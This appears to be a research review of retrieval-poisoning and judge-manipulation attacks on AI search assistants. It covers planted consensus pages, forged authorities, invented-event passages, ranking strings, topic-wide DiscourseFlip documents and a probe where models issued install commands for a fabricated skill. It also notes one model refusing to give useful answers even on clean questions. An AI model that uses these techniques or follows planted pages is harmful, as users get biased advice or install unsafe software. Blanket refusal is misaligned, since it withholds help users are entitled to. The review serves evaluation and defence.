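Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages in SearchGEO, using Gemini-3-Flash, the model that had recommended the attacker's product most often. The synthetic-consensus attack succeeded on 17 of 44 questions (39 percent) with one page, 24 (55 percent) with two and 34 (77 percent) with three. The individual increases are only 7 and 10 questions, but the overall doubling is too large to be luck. The citation-chain attack followed the same pattern.

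The success rate stayed roughly the same whether Chen and colleagues planted one, two or three copies of a forged-authority page. They conclude that success depends on the diversity of sources rather than on repetition.

The first half of that conclusion has good support, but the second half is less secure because the repeated page came from a different attack. A single consensus page succeeded on 39 percent of questions, while a single forged authority had succeeded on 27 percent in the main experiment, so the two kinds of page may have differed in strength even without repetition. The comparison lacks a condition with three copies of one consensus page. Distinct pages also bring different arguments and genres, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, so the rise to 77 percent may not come from the number of apparent supporters.

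The flat result suggests that the loss of honest results alone doesn't explain the increase, because three copies of a page displace as many honest results as three different pages do.

Chen and colleagues also moved the three planted pages around the list of ten results. The consensus attack succeeded on 77.3 percent of questions with the pages at the top, 63.6 percent in the middle and 76.7 percent at the bottom (p = 0.27). For the citation chain, the figures were 69.0, 64.3 and 65.1 percent (p = 0.89). They found no significant effect of rank, but about 44 questions per position are too few to rule one out. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the 95 percent interval for the consensus attack extends from a success rate 5 points higher in the middle to one 32 points higher at the top. Planted pages can still work on this model without being in the top positions.

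### Differences between models

The main SearchGEO experiment allows a comparison of these attacks across all 13 models.

| Model | Forged authority (1 source) | Synthetic consensus (3 sources) | Authority plus citation chain (3 sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
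| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

*Attack success rate by model, June 2026.*

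On all ten non-Gemini models, the citation chain did at least as well as plain consensus. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend an unfamiliar product only when an authority backs it. Plain consensus did better on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To explain this, they propose that a prominent authority may prompt a model to check the claim, while a few ordinary pages that agree contain nothing unusual to check.

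Some models fairly clearly yield more to authority with citations, but there is hardly any evidence that others yield more to plain consensus. The citation chain won 13 recommendations to 1 on Kimi K2.6, 27 to 15 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 33 to 20 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Consensus won 32 to 29 on Gemini 3 Flash and 23 to 22 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but chance alone could explain gaps this small.

If a visible authority does prompt checking, Gemini 3 Flash should run more follow-up searches in response to the citation chain than to plain consensus. Chen and colleagues report search counts by model but not by attack, so this remains untested. The conditions also overlap. Their worked example of synthetic consensus, about a diabetes supplement, includes a brief from an invented institutional consortium, which is itself a claimed authority. Their forged authorities range from an institutional study to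 a forum post by a supposed expert, and these may not be equally persuasive.

The effect of citations also depends on the topic. Averaged over the models, consensus and the citation chain each succeeded on 42.0 percent of legal cases. In consumer technology, the chain succeeded on 65.7 percent of cases and consensus on 38.5 percent. A tester who used only legal questions would therefore see no effect from citations.

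The most resistant models seem to resist in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relies more on what it learned in training. If so, its resistance may be weaker on subjects that its training didn't cover, such as a kettle released last month. Searching more doesn't protect a model by itself, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times per question and still recommended the attacker's product in 9.1 percent of all attacks.

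Results for one model don't transfer reliably to others in the same family either. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 56 of its 264 attack cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 68, but only 33 of those cases were the same. That leaves 23 cases where only Pro failed and 35 where only Flash did.

### Agreement asserted inside one passage

An attacker who can plant only one page can still claim that many sources agree. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack in which a language model writes a single passage that states the accepted answer, describes an invented event that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. In one example, the passage first credits Greg Wise with playing Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. It then reports the discovery of old studio contracts and names several film organisations that now credit Hugh Grant.

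The invented event probably matters because it makes the honest pages look out of date. A model that also retrieves a correct cast list may then treat it as old information rather than as evidence against the planted claim.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. It succeeded on 86 to 91 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent from HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent from MS MARCO. The highest rates, on Natural Questions, came from an unrealistic collection in which nearly half the passages were false (100 planted and only 115 to 127 genuine).

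MS MARCO is a better test because it has 9,139 genuine passages. Lu and colleagues used it to compare five attacks, each limited to one planted passage per question. We can roughly estimate how persuasive the planted passages were by dividing each attack's success rate by the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the model.

| Planted passage | Reached the model | Attack success rate, four models | Success when it reached the model |
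|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 88% | 34–43% | 39–49% |
| Fixed wording that calls the correct answer outdated | 83% | 28–45% | 34–54% |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | 83% | 58–62% | 70–75% |
| Chain of evidence plus an authority | 77% | 53–61% | 69–79% |
| Invented event plus many authorities (ToxicRAG) | 66% | 61–63% | 92–95% |

The ToxicRAG passages reached the model least often but almost always succeeded when they did. This isn't visible in the overall success rates, which are nearly equal for the last three attacks. The calculation assumes that an attack never succeeds without a planted passage, which is only approximately true.

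The exact figures are unreliable, however. Lu and colleagues ran each test only once, and the attacks may have faced different questions. In a later test with the same stated settings, ToxicRAG's success rate with Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions was 71 percent, not 88. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest rival attack, which was at most 11 points in any comparison.

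The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of asserted agreement. Requesting 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 authorities made little difference to the success rate, which suggests that naming more than five adds little. But every version requested at least five authorities and included the invented event. A tester could separate the two elements by writing four versions of each passage: one with neither, one with only the event, one with only the agreement, and one with both.

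Some of the answers scored as successes were also only partial successes. One that Lu and colleagues list as a success begins "According to the revised narrative" and then gives the false date. A reader would still get the wrong date, but also a hint that someone had revised it.

### Bandwagon wording and model judges

Claims of agreement may also influence judge models. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack on five judges, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program picked one of eight edits, had a small model apply it to an answer, and sent the result to the judge for scoring. It did this 25 times, learning which edits worked and keeping the best-scoring versions. The attack succeeded more than 65 percent of the time and typically raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale.

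One of the eight edits was bandwagon wording, which presents an opinion as widely held. The paper illustrates it with a claim that most developers agree about a programming language, but the example given to the rewriting model adds a note that most earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks. These are different manipulations, because the claim about developers supports the answer's content, while the note about evaluators directly suggests a score.

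The published success rates cover all eight edits together, so they don't show how much the bandwagon wording contributed. Another edit added an invented book reference, and the rest changed things like length, formatting and cheerfulness. The invented reference adds a new factual claim, although Yang and colleagues call the edits "semantics-preserving". They had GPT-5 rate how well each edit preserved the original meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. The invented reference scored lowest, at 0.717, and the bandwagon edit scored 0.940.

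The result applies to retrieval tests scored by a judge model, because the assistant may repeat a planted sentence about expert agreement in its answer, which the judge then reads. A tester should therefore have people score a sample of answers, including some that mention authorities or agreement.

### Repetition and paraphrase in earlier models

*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeating a claim makes a model more likely to accept it. The researchers first recorded what each model answered from memory. They then gave it a sentence that contradicted this answer and asked it to choose between its own answer, the new one and "uncertain". Some versions repeated the sentence, and others added paraphrases of it.

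| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | Sentence plus two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 72.8% | 86.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% |

*How often each model chose the new answer on Natural Questions.*

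Li and colleagues emphasise that paraphrases beat exact repetition on every model. But exact repetition alone changed many of the answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2. On GPT-4 it added 33 points, and replacing the repeats with paraphrases added only 6 more.

Adding detail had much less effect on GPT-4 than repeating the claim. When three sentences supported the new answer with further details, GPT-4 chose it 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for a single plain sentence on the same questions. Li and colleagues present paraphrasing as a useful technique because they wanted models to accept updated facts, but it would help an attacker equally.

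Exact repetition had a strong effect in Li and colleagues' experiment but none in SearchGEO, perhaps because the settings were very different. Li and colleagues put every repetition in one short passage, with no named sources and no competing evidence apart from the model's own memory. A model may treat a sentence repeated there as emphasis, but a page repeated in search results as a duplicate. Li and colleagues also used models that were two years older. Their experiment is a reason to test exact repetition, but it doesn't show how current search agents respond to it.

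### More publishers with the same evidence

SearchGEO increased the number of reports and the number of apparent publishers at the same time, while in November 2026 Boots changed only the publishers. A Qwen3-4B model had to write short briefs about fictional events or resources, covering details such as an event's date and capacity. For each brief, it read another agent's assessment and three reports whose sources it could see. It could mark a claim as verified.

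The model wrongly marked an unsupported claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0 percent) when it saw three distinct reports of the claim from one publisher. It did so in 47 of 60 cases (78.3 percent) when the reports came from several publishers but all relied on the same unsupported source. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.00 after correction for multiple tests). The error rate was also 75.0 percent when the model saw one report three times.

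This is weak evidence against the idea that more names automatically make a claim more convincing, because the model was already wrong so often. With a single publisher, it verified the false claim in all 30 event briefs, so adding publishers couldn't raise that count. Only the 30 resource briefs left room for an increase, and there the count rose from 15 to 17.

The 95 percent interval for the overall difference runs from 0.0 to 8.3 points. A lower limit of exactly zero implies that no brief changed in the other direction, so two briefs changed and 58 didn't, which gives p = 0.5 on an exact McNemar test. One publisher had failed to mislead the model on 15 briefs, and adding more publishers misled it on two of those. That is 13 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 40 percent, so the data are compatible with both almost no effect and a large one.

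Qwen3-4B's small size, about 4 billion parameters, adds to the doubt. A model that accepts most unsupported reports from one publisher may not be weighing its sources at all, and the number of publishers could have more effect on a model that does weigh them. Boots also warns against treating the result as proof that agents resist social pressure.

The difference may also be small because the reports' shared origin was visible to the model. A model that used this information would rightly give the additional publishers no extra weight, but it could still wrongly accept the original claim. The pages in SearchGEO's consensus attack didn't cite one another, so their hidden common origin may partly explain why adding more of them had such a large effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because adding sources also raised the success rate on Gemini-3-Flash in the citation chain, where the review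 openly cited the planted authority and the forum post cited both.

When the claims were true, the model gave the correct answer in all 60 cases, whether the support came from a single publisher or from independent sources. It could evidently use good evidence, but a perfect score in both conditions can't show whether it gave more weight to independent support.

### A test of independence

A fairer test would keep three reports in every condition and change one count at a time. For the claim about the Birch's switch, four sets of reports are enough.

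| Three reports about the switch | Distinct reports | Publishers | Evidence roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner's complaint, shown three times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rewrites of the complaint on one site | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rewrites of the complaint on three sites | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three sites' separate tests of the switch | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As with minimal pairs, the reports' length and position and the honest pages around them should stay the same. The tester should choose claims that the model accepts perhaps 30 to 50 percent of the time after reading a single report, so that the rate has room to rise or fall. If adding publishers made the model start accepting the claim on 20 percent of all questions and stop accepting it on 5 percent, the tester would need about 85 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

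The test should include two versions of the rewrites, one that mentions the original complaint and one that doesn't. Without that mention, the assistant may be unable to tell three rewrites from three separate reports, and a better model wouldn't necessarily help. If the rewrites all mention the same complaint and the assistant still treats them as three separate tests, the failure is in how it weighs what it has read.

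Suppose the assistant warns shoppers about the switch in 20 percent of runs with no reports, 70 percent with three separate tests, and 65 percent with three rewrites that openly cite the same complaint. The 50-point rise after the separate tests may be reasonable, but the 45-point rise after the rewrites is a problem because the assistant is giving one complaint nearly as much weight as three tests.

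## Testing one-sided selections of true statements

The story about the Birch's failing switch was false, so a careful check could expose it. A page can also mislead when every sentence on it is true, which leaves a fact-checker nothing to refute. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether quietness matters more than speed in a kettle. The question has no correct answer, but a fair reply would mention that the Alder is quieter and that the Birch boils a litre 30 seconds sooner. The maker of the Alder has at least three ways to bias that reply towards its kettle without lying.

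| Technique | What the planted page does | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of facts | Reports the noise measurements and omits the boiling times | The wording of the facts it includes |
| Emphasis | Opens with the noise measurements and gives the boiling times in the last line | The facts and their wording |
| Framing | Says that the Alder takes "half a minute" longer, where a rival would say "18 percent" | The facts and their order |

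A tester can compare each version with a balanced page that gives both facts in plain wording. Most published attacks mix the three techniques, so it is hard to tell which one changed the answer.

### Measuring how far a text leans

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, planted passages that were meant to be factually correct but one-sided. Their 2026 revision names the attack Epistemic Bias Injection. To measure its effect they needed a number for how far a text leans towards one side, and they wanted one that didn't require people to label thousands of passages. Their polarization score takes three steps:

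1. A language model writes several passages that answer the question from different standpoints.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), as a retriever does. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most. This direction is the polarization axis, u.
3. The score of any other text d is the projection of its vector e(d) onto that axis.

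PS(d) = u · e(d)

The bias that an attack causes is the change in this score, which they calculate both for the retrieved passages and for the answer:

retrieval bias = | average PS of the passages retrieved under attack − average PS of those retrieved without it |

response bias = | PS(answer under attack) − PS(answer without it) |

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example with five passages about kettles.

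| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is what counts | (−0.70, −0.40) | −0.8 |
| Speed counts for a little more | (−0.26, −0.32) | −0.4 |
| It depends on the household | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Quietness counts for a little more | (0.38, 0.16) | 0.4 |
| Quietness is what counts | (0.58, 0.56) | 0.8 |

These vectors vary most in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which accounts for 98 percent of their variance. The last passage therefore scores 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.8.

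Suppose a clean system retrieves these same five passages, with an average score of 0. The attacker plants three pages that score 0.7 each, which replace all but the second and third passages. The average becomes (3 × 0.7 − 0.4 + 0) / 5 = 0.34, so the retrieval bias is 0.34. If the answer's score rises from −0.05 to 0.20, the response bias is 0.25.

This method doesn't guarantee that the axis represents opinion. If two of the five passages were personal stories and the others were test reports, the vectors might vary most by genre. Wu and Saxena compared the scores with a model's stance ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. That is good evidence that the score usually orders texts by stance, at least as rated by a model, but it doesn't show that a shift of 0.1 means the same thing on two different questions. The formulas also discard the direction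 of the shift, so a tester should keep the sign and count movement away from the attacker's side separately.

### What one-sided passages did to the answers

Wu and Saxena used 452 open questions and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages. For each question, a model wrote eight passages with different views, and the researchers picked the passage at each end of the axis. The model then wrote ten variants of each picked passage, and the researchers planted one, five or ten variants from one side at a time. The attacker couldn't see the system's retriever, so the attacker scored the passages with a different embedding model. The system retrieved five passages per question and answered three times from the same five.

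When a single passage was planted, the system retrieved it for nearly every question. Five planted passages made up 92 to 93 percent of what the model read, and ten made up 97 to 98 percent.

| Model | One planted passage | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79–100% | 132–179% | 140–178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67–92% | 125–203% | 132–203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36–40% | 115–185% | 122–201% |

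*Average shift in the answer's polarization score, as a percentage of the score's average size without an attack. Each range covers attacks in the two directions.*

Percentages above 100 make the shifts look large because the denominator is small. Without an attack, the average size of the score was only 0.060 for the DeepSeek model, so its largest shift was about 0.12. On questions adapted from HotpotQA, ten planted passages in one direction caused a shift of 446 percent, compared with 132 percent on the Wikipedia questions. But the HotpotQA average started at 0.013, so the actual shift was smaller, at 0.058 compared with 0.079.

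Wu and Saxena's conclusion that larger models are no more robust holds with five or ten planted passages, when the model had almost nothing else to read. With one planted passage and four others, GPT-4.1 shifted only about half as much as the two smaller models. The one-passage setup is the fairer test of whether a model can weigh a slanted source against honest ones, and nobody has published results from it for the frontier models of late 2026.

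The instructions may have increased the effect by telling the answering model to form its own conclusion rather than simply summarise or list the passages. A search assistant that normally sets out both sides might shift less. The planted passages are also less certain to be true than the attack's description suggests, because Wu and Saxena relied on a language model to keep to the facts and checked the result with an automated tool that also rejected many claims in the genuine pages.

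### The effect of one opposing argument

The planted passages displaced nearly all the honest ones, so the shifts could come from what the model read or from what it no longer read. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) provide evidence on this in *MILLSTONE*, using arguments people had written for human readers. They took 107 disputed issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against, and rephrased each as a neutral choice between two positions. Models then chose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

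When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time after reading only arguments against.

Adding one opposing argument could undo much of this. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it took the critical side every time. When it also read one argument for the law, it did so 6.7 percent of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

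An attacker may therefore gain more by pushing the last opposing page out of the results than by adding another supporting page. A tester should record how many opposing passages remain in the model's context and how many planted ones enter it.

These examples are at the high end. In 38.6 percent of model-issue combinations, the model chose the same side at least 95 percent of the time before reading anything. For each of the five models tested on every issue, there were some issues where one-sided arguments changed nothing. Arguments occasionally backfired. After reading only arguments against a TikTok ban, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the ban 12.2 percentage points more often.

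Triedman and Shmatikov also give each model an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4 scored 7.14 on the full set of issues, and Grok 3 scored 10.58 on the ten that most divided the other models. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the two models are hard to sway, because the score counts only changes of side and gives the most weight to changes caused by balanced arguments. A model that began firmly on one side and always followed the majority of the arguments would score only about 33.

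With no arguments in its context, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3 percent of the time, and it often refused on several other political issues. The refusals disappeared once the context contained arguments, even when each side had the same number. A planted page could therefore turn a refusal into an opinion without persuading the model. To detect this, a tester needs both a run with a balanced control page and a run with no page.

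Forcing the models to choose between two positions probably exaggerates all these shifts, because an ordinary assistant can say that people disagree. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, nobody had optimised these arguments for a model, so the results make it plausible that the choice of arguments alone can reverse an answer.

### From one question to the subjects around it

Triedman and Shmatikov put the arguments into the context themselves. Three papers from a group based mainly at Wuhan University study how an attacker could get one-sided documents retrieved, each with a broader target than the one before.

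Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, raised the rank of existing documents that took the attacker's side, without changing their arguments. They first got the system to reveal which passages it had retrieved, and used these to train a copy of its retriever. They then used the copy to find a short string of words that would raise a document's rank when added to its start. The system read only the top three documents, so promoting a few from one side could keep it from reading any from the other.

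The experiments covered 30 ProCon topics on Llama-3-8B, Mixtral and Vicuna. The attack changed the answer's stance on 30 to 57 percent of topics, depending on the model, the retriever and the direction. Without the attack, asking the same question twice changed the stance on 7 to 10 percent, so random variation doesn't explain most of the effect. The average shift was about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2. The 50 percent shift in opinion reported in the abstract seems to mean half a point on that scale, or a quarter of its length.

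People who used the manipulated system also ended up with opinions further in the attacker's direction than people who used a clean one. The difference on a seven-point scale was 0.7 points for genetically modified organisms, 0.9 for corporate income tax and 2.0 for medical aid in dying.

*FlippedRAG* needed separate documents for each question. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited a document so that a system would retrieve it for a set of questions on one topic. A language model listed points that the questions had in common, then added any that the document lacked, without changing its stance. A limit on the number of edits kept the new version close to the original. On the same kind of stance measure, the average shift was 0.5, and the opinions of people who used the system shifted by more than 16 percent. The attacker writes some of the material, so this attack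 no longer relies purely on selection.

In June 2026 the group moved the planted text away from the target question in *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In its example, an attacker wants people to believe that there is an AI bubble in the stock market. Planting text on that exact question is conspicuous, and a search company may already treat it as sensitive. The attacker instead plants documents that a system will retrieve for questions about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment or the dot-com crash. Each answer slightly supports the idea of a bubble, and the user may never ask the target question.

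The attack starts by mapping the subjects around a topic. It links two subjects if their questions bring up similar search results or if a language model judges them to be logically connected. An AI agent then drafts a document for one cluster of subjects, tests it on a substitute model, and extends it to neighbouring clusters as long as it still works on the original subjects.

Gong and colleagues tested 40 topics with an average of 146 questions each. They planted ten documents per topic, and the system retrieved five passages per question. They generated the answers with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that other developers had altered to remove refusals. Unaltered models might have declined to take sides more often.

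| Retriever | Questions for which a planted document reached the model | Answers that moved towards the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39–44% | 27–33% |
| DPR | 21–23% | 14–18% |
| Qwen-Embedding | 13–16% | 12–14% |

*Ranges cover both models and both directions.*

The coverage in the last column was well above that of the older attacks on the BGE retriever, none of which exceeded 15 percent. However, some of the measured coverage is noise. When Gong and colleagues ran *Topic-FlipRAG* against Qwen-Embedding, the planted text reached the model for only about 1 percent of questions, yet 5 to 6 percent of answers moved towards the attacker's side. At least 3 or 4 points of any coverage figure may therefore be unrelated to the attack. Subtracting them makes little difference for BGE but removes perhaps a third of the effect for Qwen-Embedding.

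The reported figure of 6.8 planted documents per 100 questions is based on ten documents for 146 questions, so it counts every question the attacker targeted, including those whose answers did not move. The attacker needed about 21 to 57 documents per 100 answers that moved. An attacker who can generate the documents automatically could still produce that many easily, but it is three to eight times the reported figure.

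### What the user study measured

Gong and colleagues also tested *DiscourseFlip* on 81 college students, using Joe Biden and LeBron James as topics. One group used a clean system and another used a manipulated one. Both groups gave their opinions before and after four rounds of questions on each topic. A third group used the manipulated system and judged whether anyone had tampered with it.

In the group that used the manipulated system, 51.85 percent of people shifted towards the attacker's side. The published percentages fit three groups of 27, which would make this 14 people, with a 95 percent interval from about 34 to 69 percent. Opinions in the clean group stayed largely stable on average, but some people in any group will shift towards the attacker's side by chance, and the paper doesn't say how many in the clean group did. Anyone who repeats the study should report how many people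 shifted that way in each of these two groups.

Gong and colleagues report that more than 85 percent of participants either saw no manipulation or misidentified its target. This finding on detection is weaker than it sounds because it combines two very different outcomes.

| Judgment | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed manipulation and named the target | 22% | 7% |
| Noticed manipulation but named something else | 52% | 41% |
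| Saw nothing unusual | 26% | 52% |

Across the two topics, about 61 percent of the judgments were that somebody had manipulated the answers. People who had been told to look for manipulation often suspected it, but they had trouble working out its purpose. Nobody asked the same question about the clean system, so some of them may have been suspicious of any AI answer about Joe Biden.

### The existing corpus as a baseline

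Wu and Saxena measure bias as a departure from what the existing collection produces, without trying to define a neutral answer. This is sensible in an experiment, because people who disagree about an issue will also disagree about what neutral means, and the tester knows exactly which passages somebody added.

The formula measures a change, however, and a change alone does not establish bias. Suppose one company's document store has five pages on kettles with an average score of −0.4, and another's has five with an average of 0.4. If a balanced page that scores 0 replaces a page with the average score in each store, the averages move to −0.32 and 0.32. The formula gives a retrieval bias of 0.08 for both stores, although the new page made both less one-sided.

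The baseline also includes anything that was already there. If the maker of the Alder planted its pages last year, they count as normal in this year's snapshot, and an honest page about speed then looks abnormal. The axis also depends on a judgment, because a model chose which views to write up, and only those views could form the two ends.

Besides the clean answer, it helps to record the answer that the model gives after reading equal numbers of arguments for each side, as Triedman and Shmatikov did. An attack that moves the answer away from both has made it more one-sided by either standard. If the attack moves the answer away from the clean one but towards the balanced one, the original collection may have been slanted. This comparison makes the choice of balanced arguments visible, but it doesn't settle what is neutral, because somebody still has to make that choice.

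### Whether framing adds anything to selection

Wu and Saxena argue that framing is unlikely to be an independent line of attack. Their experiment can't test this because they told the model that wrote the planted passages to match the example's tone and strength as well as its viewpoint, so the facts and the tone changed together.

Other results partly support them. Rewriting web pages in an authoritative style had little effect in experiments by Wan and colleagues and by Puerto and colleagues. In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues had a model rewrite every retrieved document in neutral language while keeping its facts. This almost eliminated an attack based on planted instructions but only slightly weakened the three that relied on evidence and argument. If persuasive language had caused most of those three attacks' effect, the neutral rewrites should have weakened them much more.

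But a rewrite that removes emotional language may well keep a hedge, since a hedge is part of what a sentence claims. Kwon found that the word "probably" could reverse a model's decision when a single note was the only evidence. In a test included only for comparison in *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues added one sentence to documents on the opposing side, saying that experts considered the claims unreliable. The sentence added no facts about the topic, but it moved the stance on 12 of 30 topics in one direction and 8 of 30 in the other, compared with 2 of 30 when they asked the clean system again. It does make a claim about experts, so it isn't pure framing, and an attacker would have to edit an opponent's page to use it. The result still shows that discrediting the other side can work without a better selection of facts.

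Wu and Saxena are therefore probably right about language that strengthens the attacker's own case, but not about language that weakens the opposing one. Their score might also miss weakening language, because "the Birch boils faster" and "the Birch may boil faster" could have very similar embeddings. A tester should check that the score separates such pairs before relying on it.

A direct test needs four versions of the same page, built from a pool of true statements about noise and speed. The figures are invented.

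| | Plain wording | Wording that favours quietness |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts from both sides** | 50% | 62% |
| **Facts about noise only** | 75% | 78% |

*Share of answers that say quietness matters more.*

In this example, framing adds 12 points when the page includes both sides (top row) but only 3 when it leaves out speed (bottom row). Someone who tested only the bottom row would conclude that framing hardly matters. But the top row applies when an attacker can't remove the facts about speed because honest pages supply them.

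### Where advocacy ends and attack begins

A campaign group that publishes its best true arguments under its own name is doing ordinary advocacy, even if every search assistant repeats them. Advocacy does not become an attack just because its arguments are one-sided or have a large effect. The arguments in *MILLSTONE* were one-sided and sometimes completely reversed a model's answer, but the people who wrote them were only arguing for what they believed. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say whether models should be more or less open to such arguments. They point out that users will tend to approve of this openness when the arguments seem right and object to it when they seem wrong.

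The better evidence of an attack is how someone spreads the text. *FlippedRAG* adds strings to raise a document's ranking, and these strings mean nothing to a human reader. An attacker can also post ten variants of one passage as though ten people had written them, which misrepresents how many people hold the view, or hide who paid for a page, which misrepresents whose view it is. All three tactics can accompany text in which every sentence is true, and a tester who reads only the text will miss the last two.

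*DiscourseFlip* is the hardest case because its planted documents could look much like legitimate commentary. A columnist who believes in an AI bubble might properly write about Microsoft's spending, the dot-com crash and poor returns on investment, and mention the bubble each time. The planted documents would differ in having a hidden common author and a plan to cover the questions around a topic that the search company protects, neither of which is visible on any one page.

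A test report should keep the size of the shift in the assistant's answer separate from any judgment about whoever caused it. If the maker of the Alder kettle publishes one signed page about kettle noise and the assistant stops mentioning speed, the user gets a worse answer even though nobody attacked the assistant. If the maker spreads the same text over five sites under invented names, the answer may shift no further, but there is also a deception to trace.

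## When the influenced answer becomes an action

A user who reads "buy the Alder" can still check the reviews or ignore the advice, but one who has told an agent to order the better kettle may see no evidence until the parcel arrives. A mistaken belief can also lead an agent to install software, click a button, grant a permission or pass work to another agent, often before anyone has checked the reason.

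An agent told to buy one of the two kettles must also choose between them, even if it would describe them as nearly equal in a written answer. If a planted page moves the agent from slightly favouring the Birch to slightly favouring the Alder, a test that scores only written answers may record a small shift in stance, but the agent will buy the Alder instead of the Birch.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures this effect in shopping agents by finding the price difference that has the same effect on the agent's choice as each sales cue. The strongest popularity claim was worth 21.4 percent, or £10.70 on a £50 kettle, and a claim of relevant authority was worth 19.8 percent. A scarcity claim was worth only 1.6 percent. Yet the agent preferred the product marked as scarce when prices were equal, so a test with equal prices would have made the scarcity cue look strong.

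### Installing a fabricated add-on

SearchGEO's main experiment measured recommendations. In a smaller probe, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model would give the user a command to install software. The probe used OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can extend with add-ons called skills. The ten scenarios involved high-stakes jobs such as payroll, travel and trading. Each model answered once from real search results and once with three planted sources that all recommended a made-up skill.

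| Search results | What the model did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean | Rejected OpenClaw or the use of its skills | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted | Gave the command to install the fabricated skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini had seemed almost immune in the main experiment. The reversal makes sense if the model relies mostly on its training, which presumably covered diabetes supplements much better than add-ons for a new assistant.

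The agreement among the three sources probably wasn't essential. In four of the scenarios, Chen and colleagues also tried a single forged authority and text hidden in a page's code, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the command every time.

Claude never gave the command, but it gave no useful answer to the clean questions either. A program that refused everything would also have scored zero, so that score doesn't show that Claude could tell a fabricated skill from a real one. The false rejections are also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues count an answer as a false rejection if it calls a legitimate target either fabricated or unsafe. The count therefore combines wrong answers, such as denying that OpenClaw exists, with answers that may be good advice, such as warning someone against letting a new add-on run the payroll.

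Chen and colleagues then rewrote four scenarios so that the skill only read information, for example by reporting flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude's false rejections disappeared, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. They conclude that Claude was reacting to the stakes of the action. This is plausible, but with only four scenarios, even a fall from four false rejections to none would give an exact McNemar p-value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

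A wider comparison covered six kinds of job on each of three platforms: OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent. With three agreeing sources planted, Claude accepted none of the 18 fabricated skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. The GPT models' three rejections were all for Anthropic Skills. In clean tests, Claude made no false rejections on Hermes Agent (three cases) or on ordinary developer tools (eight), so the false rejections may be specific to OpenClaw.

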